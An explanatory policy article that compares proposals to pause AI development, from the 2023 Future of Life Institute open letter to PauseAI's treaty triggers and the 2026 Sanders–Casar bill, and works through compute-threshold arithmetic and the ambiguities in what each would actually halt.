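# What different proposals for an AI pause would halt

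## What a pause proposal has to specify

An AI pause is a proposed stop, temporary or permanent, to some part of the work that produces more capable artificial intelligence. The idea became widely known in March 2023 through an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) describes the request as a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4, which would not affect other research or products already on the market. Campaigners, researchers and members of the US Congress have since proposed their own versions, which they call moratoriums, caps, treaties or bans. "Halt" here refers to any of these, whatever its length.

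Hardly anyone proposes to stop all AI. Even a sceptical commentary from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, treats the serious proposal as a slowdown among frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Representative Greg Casar told reporters, "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," when he presented a bill for a halt in September 2026, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. If most AI continues, someone has to be able to tell which part must stop. Wording precise enough for an outsider to do this is called an operational definition, which a slogan such as "pause AI" does not provide.

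### From the chip factory to the next model

Developers need chips to train better models, so the earliest place to intervene is the chip factory. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that a handful of suppliers provide the memory and the lithography machines. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have drafted a treaty for a halt. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) sketch a worldwide moratorium on producing new AI chips. They think rival states could check it easily, because inspectors would only have to confirm that the factories make no new cutting-edge chips. Chips already sold would keep working, so developers could still train models on the chips they have.

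Next the developer installs its chips in a data centre and wires them together. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips, by Barnett's figures. A halt at this stage would stop new construction, or allow large clusters only in buildings that inspectors can enter.

Pre-training comes next, and is the first and usually the largest training run. A model is a very long list of numbers called parameters, or weights, and a training run is any computation that sets or changes them. In pre-training, software feeds the model an enormous amount of text, split into fragments called tokens. The model predicts each next token, and the software adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Caps on training are mainly meant to limit this run.

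Post-training is everything after pre-training that changes the model's parameters. The developer fine-tunes the model on chosen examples and applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever earned a good score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when the model is used, while earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pre-training. A halt that covers only pre-training would still let developers improve models through post-training.

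Once a developer has finished training a model, its own staff can start using it immediately, before anyone outside has seen it. Running a model to get outputs, without changing its parameters, is called inference. Use by the company's own staff is internal deployment, which a ban on releases does not cover. Internal deployment is also hard to stop. Barnett points out that a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on only a few, so a government that wanted to prevent its use would have to monitor far more machines, and much smaller ones. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, since the developer could hardly prove to a rival state that no copy survived. He concludes that a halt should come before training. His argument depends on training taking far more chips than inference, and he concedes that future methods might narrow that gap.

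Public deployment begins when customers get access to a model. The developer can withdraw a model that customers reach through its servers, but not one whose parameters it has published (an "open-weight" release). A halt on release would keep a new model from customers but still let the developer use it in-house.

One of those in-house uses is research on the successor. A good model can help researchers make algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data that lower the compute needed for a given capability. When AI systems do this research themselves, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Barnett counts models that substantially speed up AI research as dangerous even if they could do no direct harm, because they can drive progress through inference alone, before any release and without another large training run. A halt could also forbid the research, but Joe Carlsmith,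 who works at the AI company Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity, judges this much harder than restricting access to chips because research is harder to monitor (*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, 2026).

### Counting the operations in a training run

Proposals to cap training need a measure of a training run's size, usually the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses. One FLOP is a single multiplication or addition. Chip makers quote FLOP per second, which measures speed. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a rule applies.

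Researchers commonly estimate the total with one line of arithmetic:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*ScAn-Bench* (2026) explains the 6. Passing a token forward through the model takes about 2 operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, or about 4 more.

A limit on parameters and a limit on training compute can rank the same models in opposite orders. *UberWeb* (2026) lists Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, so Qwen3-8B took about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Thresholds in current proposals include 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and this small model already falls between them. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of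 2020, at 175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens and 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. Qwen3-8B has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters but took more than five times the compute, because Alibaba trained it on 120 times as much text.

The estimate is rough, which matters near a threshold. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper (2020), leaves out a part of the computation called attention because it typically makes up less than a tenth of the total. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) uses a fuller count and gets results 12 to 20 per cent higher for three models in Meta's Llama 2 family. With a 20 per cent increase, a run that a developer reports as 9 × 10^24 FLOP comes to 1.08 × 10^25, which is above a 10^25 threshold.

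Some models use only some of their parameters for each token. *UberWeb* lists one, Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion at a time. The formula should use the 13 billion, which gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. An official who used all 400 billion would get about 4 × 10^25, thirty times too much.

Reinforcement learning is more complicated, because the model has to generate attempts before it can be trained on them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts three items: generating the attempts (one forward pass), checking them against a reference copy of the model (another forward pass), and updating the parameters (the usual 6 operations). By the same arithmetic as before, the total is 2 + 2 + 6, or 10 operations per parameter per token. The first four don't change the model, so the drafter of the rule has to decide whether they count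 as "training".

Training compute can also be measured without knowing anything about the model, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the running time and the share of that speed they reached. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers report the results of both methods so that a regulator can look for discrepancies. They note that no standard method yet covers all kinds of model and training.

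### What the wording has to settle

To be operational, a pause proposal has to specify which activity stops, above what threshold, who measures it and how, whom the rule binds, on what date it starts, and what condition ends it.

A pause proposal has to specify which activities it would stop. On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause on "advanced AI development", in a post that NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* reproduces. "Development" might or might not include fine-tuning an existing model. The bill that he and Casar introduced three weeks later is more specific. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* summarises the House version, under which nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause, or deploy one not yet released. A pause on only "new" models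 would also have to specify when a modified model counts as new. The law firm Freshfields describes one possible test from European Commission guidelines, under which whoever modifies a general-purpose model becomes responsible for it as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

A proposal can set its threshold by compute, parameters, capability or some combination, and PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, uses all three. A developer can estimate compute before a training run starts, whereas capability can be tested only once a model exists. But better methods make the models below a fixed compute threshold more capable every year. Thresholds also don't transfer well from one law to another. The EU's AI Act has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which triggers duties such as notification and risk assessment but prohibits nothing. Erben and colleagues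 wanted it raised to 10^26 so that regulators could concentrate on the ten or twenty most advanced models. That is a sensible way to set regulators' workload, but it has little bearing on the level at which models become dangerous.

A pause proposal has to specify who does the measuring. A company can report its own figures, a cloud provider can report its customers' usage, or inspectors can work in the data centre. These arrangements differ in what they can detect, and one that can check a declared training run may not be able to find an undeclared one.

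A proposal also has to specify whom the pause binds. A voluntary pause binds whoever agrees to it, a statute binds one country's companies, and a treaty binds its signatories. The difference could be large. MIRI's treaty draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), estimates that if the United States paused alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

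A pause proposal has to specify how its starting date applies to work in progress, since a training run may be half finished that day, or a model trained but unreleased. Erben and colleagues think developers typically know one to three weeks before final pre-training begins that a model will cross a threshold, so a rule requiring advance approval could apply at that point, unlike a rule about completed models.

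A pause proposal also has to specify how the pause ends. The open letter set a fixed period. The Sanders and Casar bill, as the Los Angeles Times describes it in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), would stop development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had set safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence, roughly AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, separates conditions for loosening a limit from conditions for ending the agreement, and finds the same tension in both. A date is easy to verify but isn't tied to whether the risk has fallen, whereas "the risk has fallen" is the right condition but very hard to verify. Someone also has to be able to approve further development. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which stops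 progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. He expects green-lighting to be harder to organise between countries, because safety evaluations may expose each country's methods to the others.

### One rule, several readings

A hypothetical rule might read, "No company may train an AI model using more than 10^25 FLOP." It looks complete because it specifies an activity (training), a threshold (10^25 FLOP) and the parties it binds (companies).

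A company might pre-train a model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP and then use another 4 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, counting all operations. If the limit applies to each run separately, both runs comply. If it applies to the model's cumulative total, the company reaches 1.1 × 10^25 and exceeds the limit partway through post-training. But if only operations that update parameters count, the ten-to-six ratio above reduces the reinforcement learning to 2.4 × 10^24 and the total to 9.4 × 10^24, which is within the limit. If the company instead sells the pre-trained model to another firm, which does the reinforcement learning, neither firm exceeds the limit unless it covers all compute used on the model, regardless of who owns it.

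A more detailed rule would close these gaps: "No one may carry out a computation that brings the total used to produce a model, by anyone and including the generation of its training material, above 10^25 FLOP." This rule would still allow people to use every model already trained, research how to get more capable models from 10^25 FLOP, and build chips to use after the rule ends, which may be what the drafter intends.

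### The proposals by date

Each entry names only the activity that the proposal would stop.

- March 2023, open letter from the Future of Life Institute: training models larger than GPT-4.
- March 2023, request by the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy to the US Federal Trade Commission: new GPT releases.
- 2023, Miotti and Wasil's draft for *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*: developing AI systems above an agreed compute threshold.
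- 2024, *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues: developing superintelligence.
- October 2024, PauseAI's proposal in its version of that month: training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, and deploying models, without approval.
- 2025, *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre: developing autonomous, general-purpose AI smarter than humans.
- 2025, the conditional treaty in *new ai safety treaty paper out*: development above a compute threshold where safety institutes find the risk unacceptable.
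- June 2025, the "Compute Pause Button" of *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025): training runs above agreed thresholds.
- July 2025, the moratorium sketched by Barnett and colleagues: producing new AI chips.
- November 2025, the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues: large training runs, and research towards superintelligence.
- Before October 2026, PauseAI's demand as restated in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*: developing advanced general-purpose AI.
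- September 2026, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of Sanders and Casar: developing advanced AI, deploying unreleased systems, and creating superintelligence.
- Reported by The Standard some time after 24 September 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari's call to fellow Democrats: developing advanced AI, and creating superintelligence.

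## The 2023 open letter and "more powerful than GPT-4"

In one short paragraph, the Future of Life Institute's March open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asks every AI lab to immediately stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for "at least 6 months". OpenAI had announced GPT-4, then its newest language model, earlier that month. Kahn (2023) reports in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that over 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The institute now counts 31,810 signatures.

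### The request, clause by clause

The only activity the letter would stop is training. Its drafters complain of a race to "develop and deploy" ever more powerful systems, yet they ask nobody to hold back a finished model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had spent more than six months on GPT-4 between the end of training and the release, as Business Insider reported. A developer that had a stronger model ready in March 2023 could have released it the next day and still kept to the letter. (One signatory, Marc Rotenberg, wanted releases stopped too, and his organisation took that request to the Federal Trade Commission.)

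The institute called for a pause of "at least 6 months" but set no maximum. It wanted labs and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which should make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". It also wanted powerful systems developed only once "we are confident" that their effects will be positive. A reader could conclude from these passages that the pause would last until the protocols existed, which might take many years. But the institute never made the protocols a condition for restarting, so a lab could also resume training after six months without them.

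The letter calls on "all AI labs" to pause, and its next sentence says the pause should include "all key actors". It defines neither term. A military programme might be a key actor without being a lab, and thousands of small labs are not key actors. It is also unclear whether full participation is a condition of the pause or only a goal. A company could say it will pause as soon as its rivals do, and quote the letter in support.

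The letter also said the pause should be "public and verifiable". A company can make a pause public by issuing a statement, but the institute gave no method for verifying one, as Kahn pointed out at the time. It did ask governments to track "large pools of computational capability", which is roughly what an inspector would need to check a pause on training. But that request is in a list of institutions to develop in parallel with the pause, so the means of verifying the pause would have arrived after it began.

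The letter calls on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the labs can't agree "quickly". It names no government or legal power and sets no deadline for the labs to agree. Wired's report, *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* (2023), described government action within six months as unlikely. According to Kahn, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who opposed the letter, told his followers that only governments could enforce a moratorium and that doing so would be awful policy.

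Most AI work would continue. The institute says it does not want "a pause on AI development in general", and it asks researchers to make today's best systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable" and so on. But if OpenAI had trained GPT-4 further to make it more accurate, the result would have been more powerful than the GPT-4 of March 2023, so the letter encourages this work but, read literally, also forbids it.

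An early draft of the letter was more concrete, adding in brackets that the pause would include "the currently-being-trained GPT-5". An OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that the company was not training GPT-5, and the final text leaves the phrase out. It covers systems "more powerful than GPT-4" but gives no way to compare a system's power with GPT-4's.

### What the FAQ changed

On 31 March the Future of Life Institute published its FAQ, which replaces "more powerful than GPT-4" with "larger than GPT-4" and omits "at least" before the six months. For a language model, "larger" normally means having more parameters. The institute's newsletter of the same day (Akhil, 2023, *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*) also describes a pause on training "large models".

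Later in the FAQ, the institute responds to the objection that nobody knows what "more powerful than GPT-4" means. It says most researchers agree that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for how powerful the model is, so a pause "could, for example, apply to training runs exceeding some threshold". It doesn't specify the threshold. The FAQ therefore uses two criteria, size and compute, which can rank models differently, as the comparison of Qwen3-8B with GPT-3 showed.

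The FAQ exempts other research and existing products, and it narrows "all AI labs" to a "very small pool of actors" able to train such models. The institute notes at the top, however, that the FAQ does not necessarily reflect the signatories' views, so signing the letter's call to pause "more powerful" systems did not mean agreeing to the FAQ's pause on "larger" ones.

### Four readings of "more powerful"

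**Parameters.** On this reading, a lab may not train a model with more parameters than GPT-4. Only OpenAI could have applied this limit, because its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) uses OpenAI's published curves to estimate that GPT-4 has about 17 trillion parameters under one set of assumptions and about 1.1 trillion under another. A rival's 5-trillion-parameter model would have been well within the limit on the first estimate and far over it on the second.

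A pause on models with more parameters than GPT-4 would also have done little to restrict OpenAI. Three weeks after the letter, Altman told an audience at MIT that the era of giant models was ending and that "we'll make them better in other ways" (Meyer, 2023, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*). A company that expects to improve its models without enlarging them can keep doing so under a limit on size.

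**Training compute** is the most practical of the four readings, since a developer knows its own figure in advance. But in March 2023 a rival didn't know GPT-4's training compute, just as it didn't know GPT-4's parameter count. *Fundamentals* pairs its larger size estimate with about 28 trillion training tokens and its smaller one with about 2 trillion. The usual formula then gives 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP for the larger estimate and 1.3 × 10^25 for the smaller (less, if GPT-4 uses only some of its parameters for each token), a difference of more than 200 times. A government could have ordered OpenAI to disclose the real figure, or a drafter could have replaced the comparison with a specific number, as PauseAI later did.

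Outsiders could help compare a new model with GPT-4 on benchmark scores. OpenAI published GPT-4's results on dozens of exams and standard tests, and anyone with access to the new model could run most of them. But GPT-4's results were very uneven, which makes the comparison difficult. OpenAI reports that it scored around the top 10 per cent of candidates on a simulated bar exam, but between the 6th and 12th percentile on a school mathematics competition and below the 5th on Codeforces, a programming contest site. On a graduate admissions test in writing, it did no better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

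GPT-4 scored 80.9 on DROP, a test of reading comprehension and arithmetic, while a system built specifically for that test had reached 88.4. Nobody would call that system more powerful in general. A benchmark rule would therefore have to specify which tests count and on how many of them a model must beat GPT-4. A careful lab could test its model at intervals during training and stop when it overtook GPT-4, but an outsider would find out only after training had ended.

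**Expected capability.** A ban on training has to work before the training happens, so in principle the relevant quantity is how capable the model will turn out to be. OpenAI had some success at forecasting this. It trained a series of small models, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a curve to their results:

L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. C is the training compute, c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are the other two constants in the fitted curve. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss when extended to the full run. OpenAI also used models with up to a thousandth of the compute to predict GPT-4's success rate on most of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks.

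The method has limits that matter for a pause. GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group of programming problems, and OpenAI says some abilities remain hard to predict. Earlier models had become worse at one task as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI also measured the loss on its own private code, so no rival could have compared its forecast with that figure. A rival could have forecast its own model's HumanEval score and compared it with GPT-4's published 67 per cent, but a regulator would have had to trust the forecast or ask for the data from all the small runs behind it.

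DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows how much the readings can differ. According to its technical report, it has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That implies about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. GPT-4's training compute is still secret, but Meyer cites a reported training cost of $100 million, while DeepSeek put its own at under $6 million. Even before post-training, DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than GPT-4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects (87.1 against 86.4), and on DROP (89.0 against 80.9).

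If the pause had still been in force, as "at least 6 months" allows, a limit on parameters would have let DeepSeek train this model, since 671 billion is below even the smaller estimate for GPT-4. A limit on compute very probably would have allowed it too, but a rule based on MMLU or DROP scores would not. The result of a rule based on expected capability would depend on what DeepSeek's engineers had forecast and whether anyone had asked them for that forecast.

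### What the signatories thought they were endorsing

Most signatories had no part in choosing the letter's wording. The institute says in its FAQ that its staff wrote the letter in consultation with the heads of several AI organisations and AI experts such as Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign.

The best evidence of what the signatories meant by signing comes from *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper by two students at MIT. They wrote to the first hundred signatories whose email addresses they could find, and to nearly every early signatory from MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signatories. Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and more than a few thought a pause unrealistic or the wrong step. Alessandro Perilli, a technology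 executive, doubted that anybody who signed expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter.

They signed anyway because they all thought AI companies were moving too fast and wanted someone to notice. Several hoped to reach regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. Only a few shared the letter's concern about human extinction or loss of control. Many more worried about misinformation, fraud, jobs or the power of a few large companies.

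The letter's signatories also disagreed about what should stop. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought developing anything more powerful than GPT-4 was unsafe, and argued that even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to do it. Perilli did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing, provided outsiders could examine the data and the training.

The sample is small and lopsided. About three quarters of the people approached did not contribute, and MIT is overrepresented. The study is also a course paper without peer review, and its figure of over 50,000 signatures is well above the 27,565 that the Future of Life Institute listed on 5 May in a PDF of the letter. We therefore can't infer from the interviews what share of all signatories wanted a real pause, but they do show that a signature is poor evidence of support for any particular version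 of a pause.

Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, signed the letter on the first day but doubted that a worldwide pause was possible, as Murray reported for the university. Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin told Wired that he didn't agree with everything in the letter. Ken Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University signed and asked for his name to be removed a day later. Samuel (2023) did not sign, but in *Response to the March 2023 'Pause Giant AI Experiments'* he regretted that signatories could not attach comments and said he might have signed if they could. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short.

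Later organisers seem to have learned from this. In July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter calling for the ability to "pace" development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz thinks the word helped because people could support preparing for a slowdown without agreeing that it should start now.

### The objection that the line was undefined

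Altman complained that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He was right about the text, though he had an obvious interest in saying so and his own company was withholding the figures that would have made the letter's threshold usable. Sameer Singh, a colleague of Baldi's who studies how language models fail, shared the signatories' worry about poorly understood models but did not sign, mainly because he found too little in the letter about concrete dangers and workable plans.

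Other critics thought a model's power was the wrong thing to measure. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington whose work the institute cites in its first footnote, wrote that the harms had never been about "too powerful A.I." She pointed to the concentration of power in the hands of people and to damage to the information people rely on. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, worried that existing models would make serious mistakes once companies connected them to the internet. If they are right, no definition of "more powerful than GPT-4" would help much, because the pause would still allow GPT-4 itself.

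The institute replied in the FAQ that the letter was meant as a first step. Its "central hope" was that the competing companies would stop and work out together how to proceed more safely. It admitted that the wider measures would take longer than six months, but argued that calling for a pause could build the political will for them.

This is a fair answer to the charge that the drafters forgot to define their terms. If only a few companies can train such models, their executives could meet and agree on a threshold in confidence. OpenAI could have told the others how much compute GPT-4 took without making the figure public. But labs can't pause "immediately", as the letter asked, if they have to negotiate a threshold first, and the pause isn't "verifiable" until they have agreed on one. In the meantime, each company could choose the reading that suited it and claim to comply.

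### The six months that followed

No leading developer announced a pause in response. But OpenAI did much of what the letter asked, though apparently for its own reasons. On the day the letter made the news, an OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company was training GPT-5. In April Altman repeated the denial and said training would not start "for some time". In May he told a US Senate hearing that OpenAI had no plans to train the model in the next six months, and in June he said there was still a lot of work to do before training it. The dates come from The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023).

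Altman said OpenAI was meanwhile doing "other things on top of GPT-4" that raised their own safety issues, which the letter had "totally left out". The Decoder took him to mean plugins, which connected the model to the internet and let it use other software. Plugins can make a system more powerful without any training, so a halt to training would not stop them.

OpenAI's competitors kept developing models after the letter. Google was working on Gemini, which The Decoder expected to be the company's most powerful system when it came out later that year. Amazon presented a new family of language models called Titan within weeks of the letter. Musk, the most famous signatory, had reportedly founded a company called X.AI and bought thousands of Nvidia chips to build a language model of his own, according to Meyer. None of this clearly broke the terms of the letter. Buying chips isn't training,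 and nobody outside Google and OpenAI could determine whether Gemini was going to be "more powerful than GPT-4".

Reiner believed the letter had slowed the companies down, but he conceded that it was impossible to know.

Politicians reacted more visibly. In April, members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act called the letter "unnecessarily alarmist", but in the same statement promised rules specifically for the large models it addressed. On 21 September, the Future of Life Institute issued a press release, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), which listed developments since March, including a stronger draft of the EU law, hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and polls showing public concern. The headline treats the six months as over, although the letter had called for a pause of at least six months.

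## PauseAI's three triggers and approval agency

PauseAI gave numerical thresholds for the phrase that the open letter had left undefined. Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, founded the campaign group in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May 2023, two months after the letter. The group proposes an international treaty that would ban training powerful general AI systems unless their safety "can be guaranteed". The rule would apply to any model that meets at least one of three triggers, based on parameters, training compute and capabilities.

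### The versions of the text

In the 9 October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI asks for a pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4". It counts a model as more powerful if the model has more than a trillion parameters, takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or has "capabilities that are expected to exceed GPT-4".

In the version of 4 February 2025, PauseAI keeps the limits on parameters and compute, but the capability trigger is now an expected score above 86 per cent on MMLU instead of a comparison with GPT-4. MMLU is the multiple-choice test on which GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 had similar scores. In the headline, PauseAI no longer mentions GPT-4 and calls for a temporary pause on training "the most powerful general AI systems". The index of its website describes the proposal in the same words.

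PauseAI also changed its proposed route to a treaty. In 2024 it wanted every UN member state to sign. By February 2025 it had concluded that AI summits weren't producing anything binding and that ordinary treaty-making might take too long, so it called for a faster process that would include the United States and China and that no single country could veto.

A third-party record of policy documents quotes several passages from a newer text, which it dates to 5 April 2026. In those passages, PauseAI calls its proposed agency the AI Safety Agency (AISA) and would let a large enough coalition of countries veto the deployment of a superhuman system even if it is safe. None of the quoted passages covers the triggers, so PauseAI may have changed the numbers again. The figures below are from February 2025 unless another date is given.

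### Approval from a billion parameters

PauseAI models its agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Besides approving deployments, the agency would approve new training runs for models "above a certain size", for example 1 billion parameters. This limit is separate from the triggers and much lower. A developer would need approval to train a model of 2 billion parameters, and would also need a guarantee of safety if the model crossed a trigger.

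The approval limit is very low by current standards. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on as much text as GPT-3 (300 billion tokens) takes about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a five-thousandth of the compute trigger. Alibaba would have needed approval to train Qwen3-8B, and a university would need it to train a model a quarter of that size. PauseAI doesn't specify what the agency should check in these cases or on what grounds it could refuse, so the agency could approve every such run on receipt of a form, or reject nearly all of them, and still comply with the proposal.

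PauseAI says it does not want to restrict narrow AI, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. But it attaches this exemption to the rule about guaranteed safety. The approval rule applies to "AI models" without qualification, so a hospital might still need permission to train a large diagnostic model.

The group deliberately left "narrow" undefined. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* explains that developers would have a strong incentive to stretch any definition, so the proposal uses the three triggers instead. That worry is reasonable, but the result is a contradiction, because a cancer detector trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP is general according to the triggers and narrow according to the example. That would be an enormous training run for a medical classifier, so perhaps nobody will have to settle the question soon.

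A more serious problem is that the triggers could miss models PauseAI does want to stop. The group says it worries about models that can manipulate people, plan strategically and write code. A company could train a model mostly on code and leave out much of the law, medicine and history that MMLU tests. That model might be an excellent programmer but score 80 per cent on MMLU and set off none of the triggers.

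### GPT-4 and its successors against the triggers

GPT-4 would probably exceed every limit. The research group Epoch AI estimates its training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the compute trigger, and even the lower estimates in *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models* exceed 10^25 FLOP and a trillion parameters. GPT-4's MMLU score of 86.4 per cent is just above the limit for that test. The triggers would therefore stop a company from training a model exactly as good as GPT-4, which the 2024 headline would allow because it rules out only "more powerful" models.

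OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion parameters and took an estimated 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Those figures are roughly an eighth of the parameter limit and half the compute limit, so only the capability trigger could stop it. Under the 2024 wording, OpenAI and the agency would have to argue over whether the model was likely to surpass GPT-4, while under the 2025 wording they would need a forecast of its MMLU score.

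DeepSeek-V3 is also within the limits on size and compute, but its MMLU score is above 86 per cent, so the treaty would have forbidden training it if DeepSeek had expected that result.

Scores near the line are harder to judge. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists 85.7 per cent for one version of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so that version missed the line by around 42 answers. PauseAI doesn't specify how to give the test, such as whether a model may reason at length before answering or try a question several times, and either could easily raise a score by that much.

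METR's own approach, set out in a template for developers' safety policies, is harder to evade. A model must score below a set limit on every benchmark in a list, and the developer commits to drawing out the model's full abilities so that the scores don't understate them. The specialised programming model described above would probably exceed the limit if the list included programming.

### A fixed score catches smaller models every year

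PauseAI says it combines the triggers because better data, training algorithms and ways of running a model can all raise performance without making the model larger. A limit on size alone would miss these gains, so the group added the capability trigger to catch smaller models that might be dangerous.

DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and slightly beat its MMLU score with about a sixth of the compute, if Epoch's estimate is right. Over that period, keeping the MMLU score fixed was therefore roughly like lowering a compute limit from 2 × 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP or lower.

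If the compute needed to score 86 per cent fell by the same factor again, it would be about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than twice what GPT-3 took in 2020 and a third of what Qwen3-8B took. The treaty would then forbid training runs that many companies can afford, even though its limits had not changed. This is an extrapolation from two models. A developer can also raise a model's score by training it on the test questions, which would bring the model under the ban without making it more dangerous.

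The widening is not a flaw if models at GPT-4's level are too dangerous to train without a guarantee, because they remain so when they become cheap to train. But a wider ban is harder to enforce. PauseAI wants to find forbidden runs by methods such as tracking chips, monitoring energy use and inspecting data centres. These can reveal a very large run, but they can't show whether a modest one will produce a model that scores 84 or 88 per cent.

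PauseAI predicts that people will eventually be able to train potentially superintelligent models for a few thousand dollars or less, perhaps on consumer hardware. It therefore also wants governments to consider limits on publishing algorithms and on improving hardware.

An earlier proposal, which Meindertsma made in 2023 with Otto Barten, director of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, would avoid some of this trouble. It would also have prohibited models likely to exceed GPT-4, but based on their training compute, corrected over time for more efficient algorithms. The limit would fall as methods improved, much as it does with a fixed score. A developer could calculate its own compute in advance, without forecasting a test result. Someone would still have to estimate how much algorithms had improved, though, and companies keep many of their best methods secret.

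### "Expected" by whom, and "guaranteed" how

The capability trigger depends on a forecast, because the treaty is meant to stop a model before it exists. PauseAI concedes that this makes a cap on capabilities "tricky". Its proposal doesn't specify who makes the forecast. The developer knows most about the planned run, but has an incentive to predict a score just under the limit, such as 85 per cent. The agency has no such incentive, but it would depend on the developer's data.

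Suppose a company honestly forecasts that a model will score 84 per cent, and the finished model scores 88. The company has arguably complied, because it didn't expect the model to cross the 86 per cent threshold. It would still need the agency's approval to deploy the model, but the proposal doesn't require it to delete the parameters. PauseAI does ask for oversight during training runs. This would largely solve the problem if it included regular tests and an order to stop at 86 per cent, but the proposal doesn't specify either.

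PauseAI doesn't define "training", so it is unclear whether the rule covers post-training, the further training of an existing model. If it does, OpenAI could not fine-tune GPT-4 without a guarantee, even to make it refuse dangerous requests.

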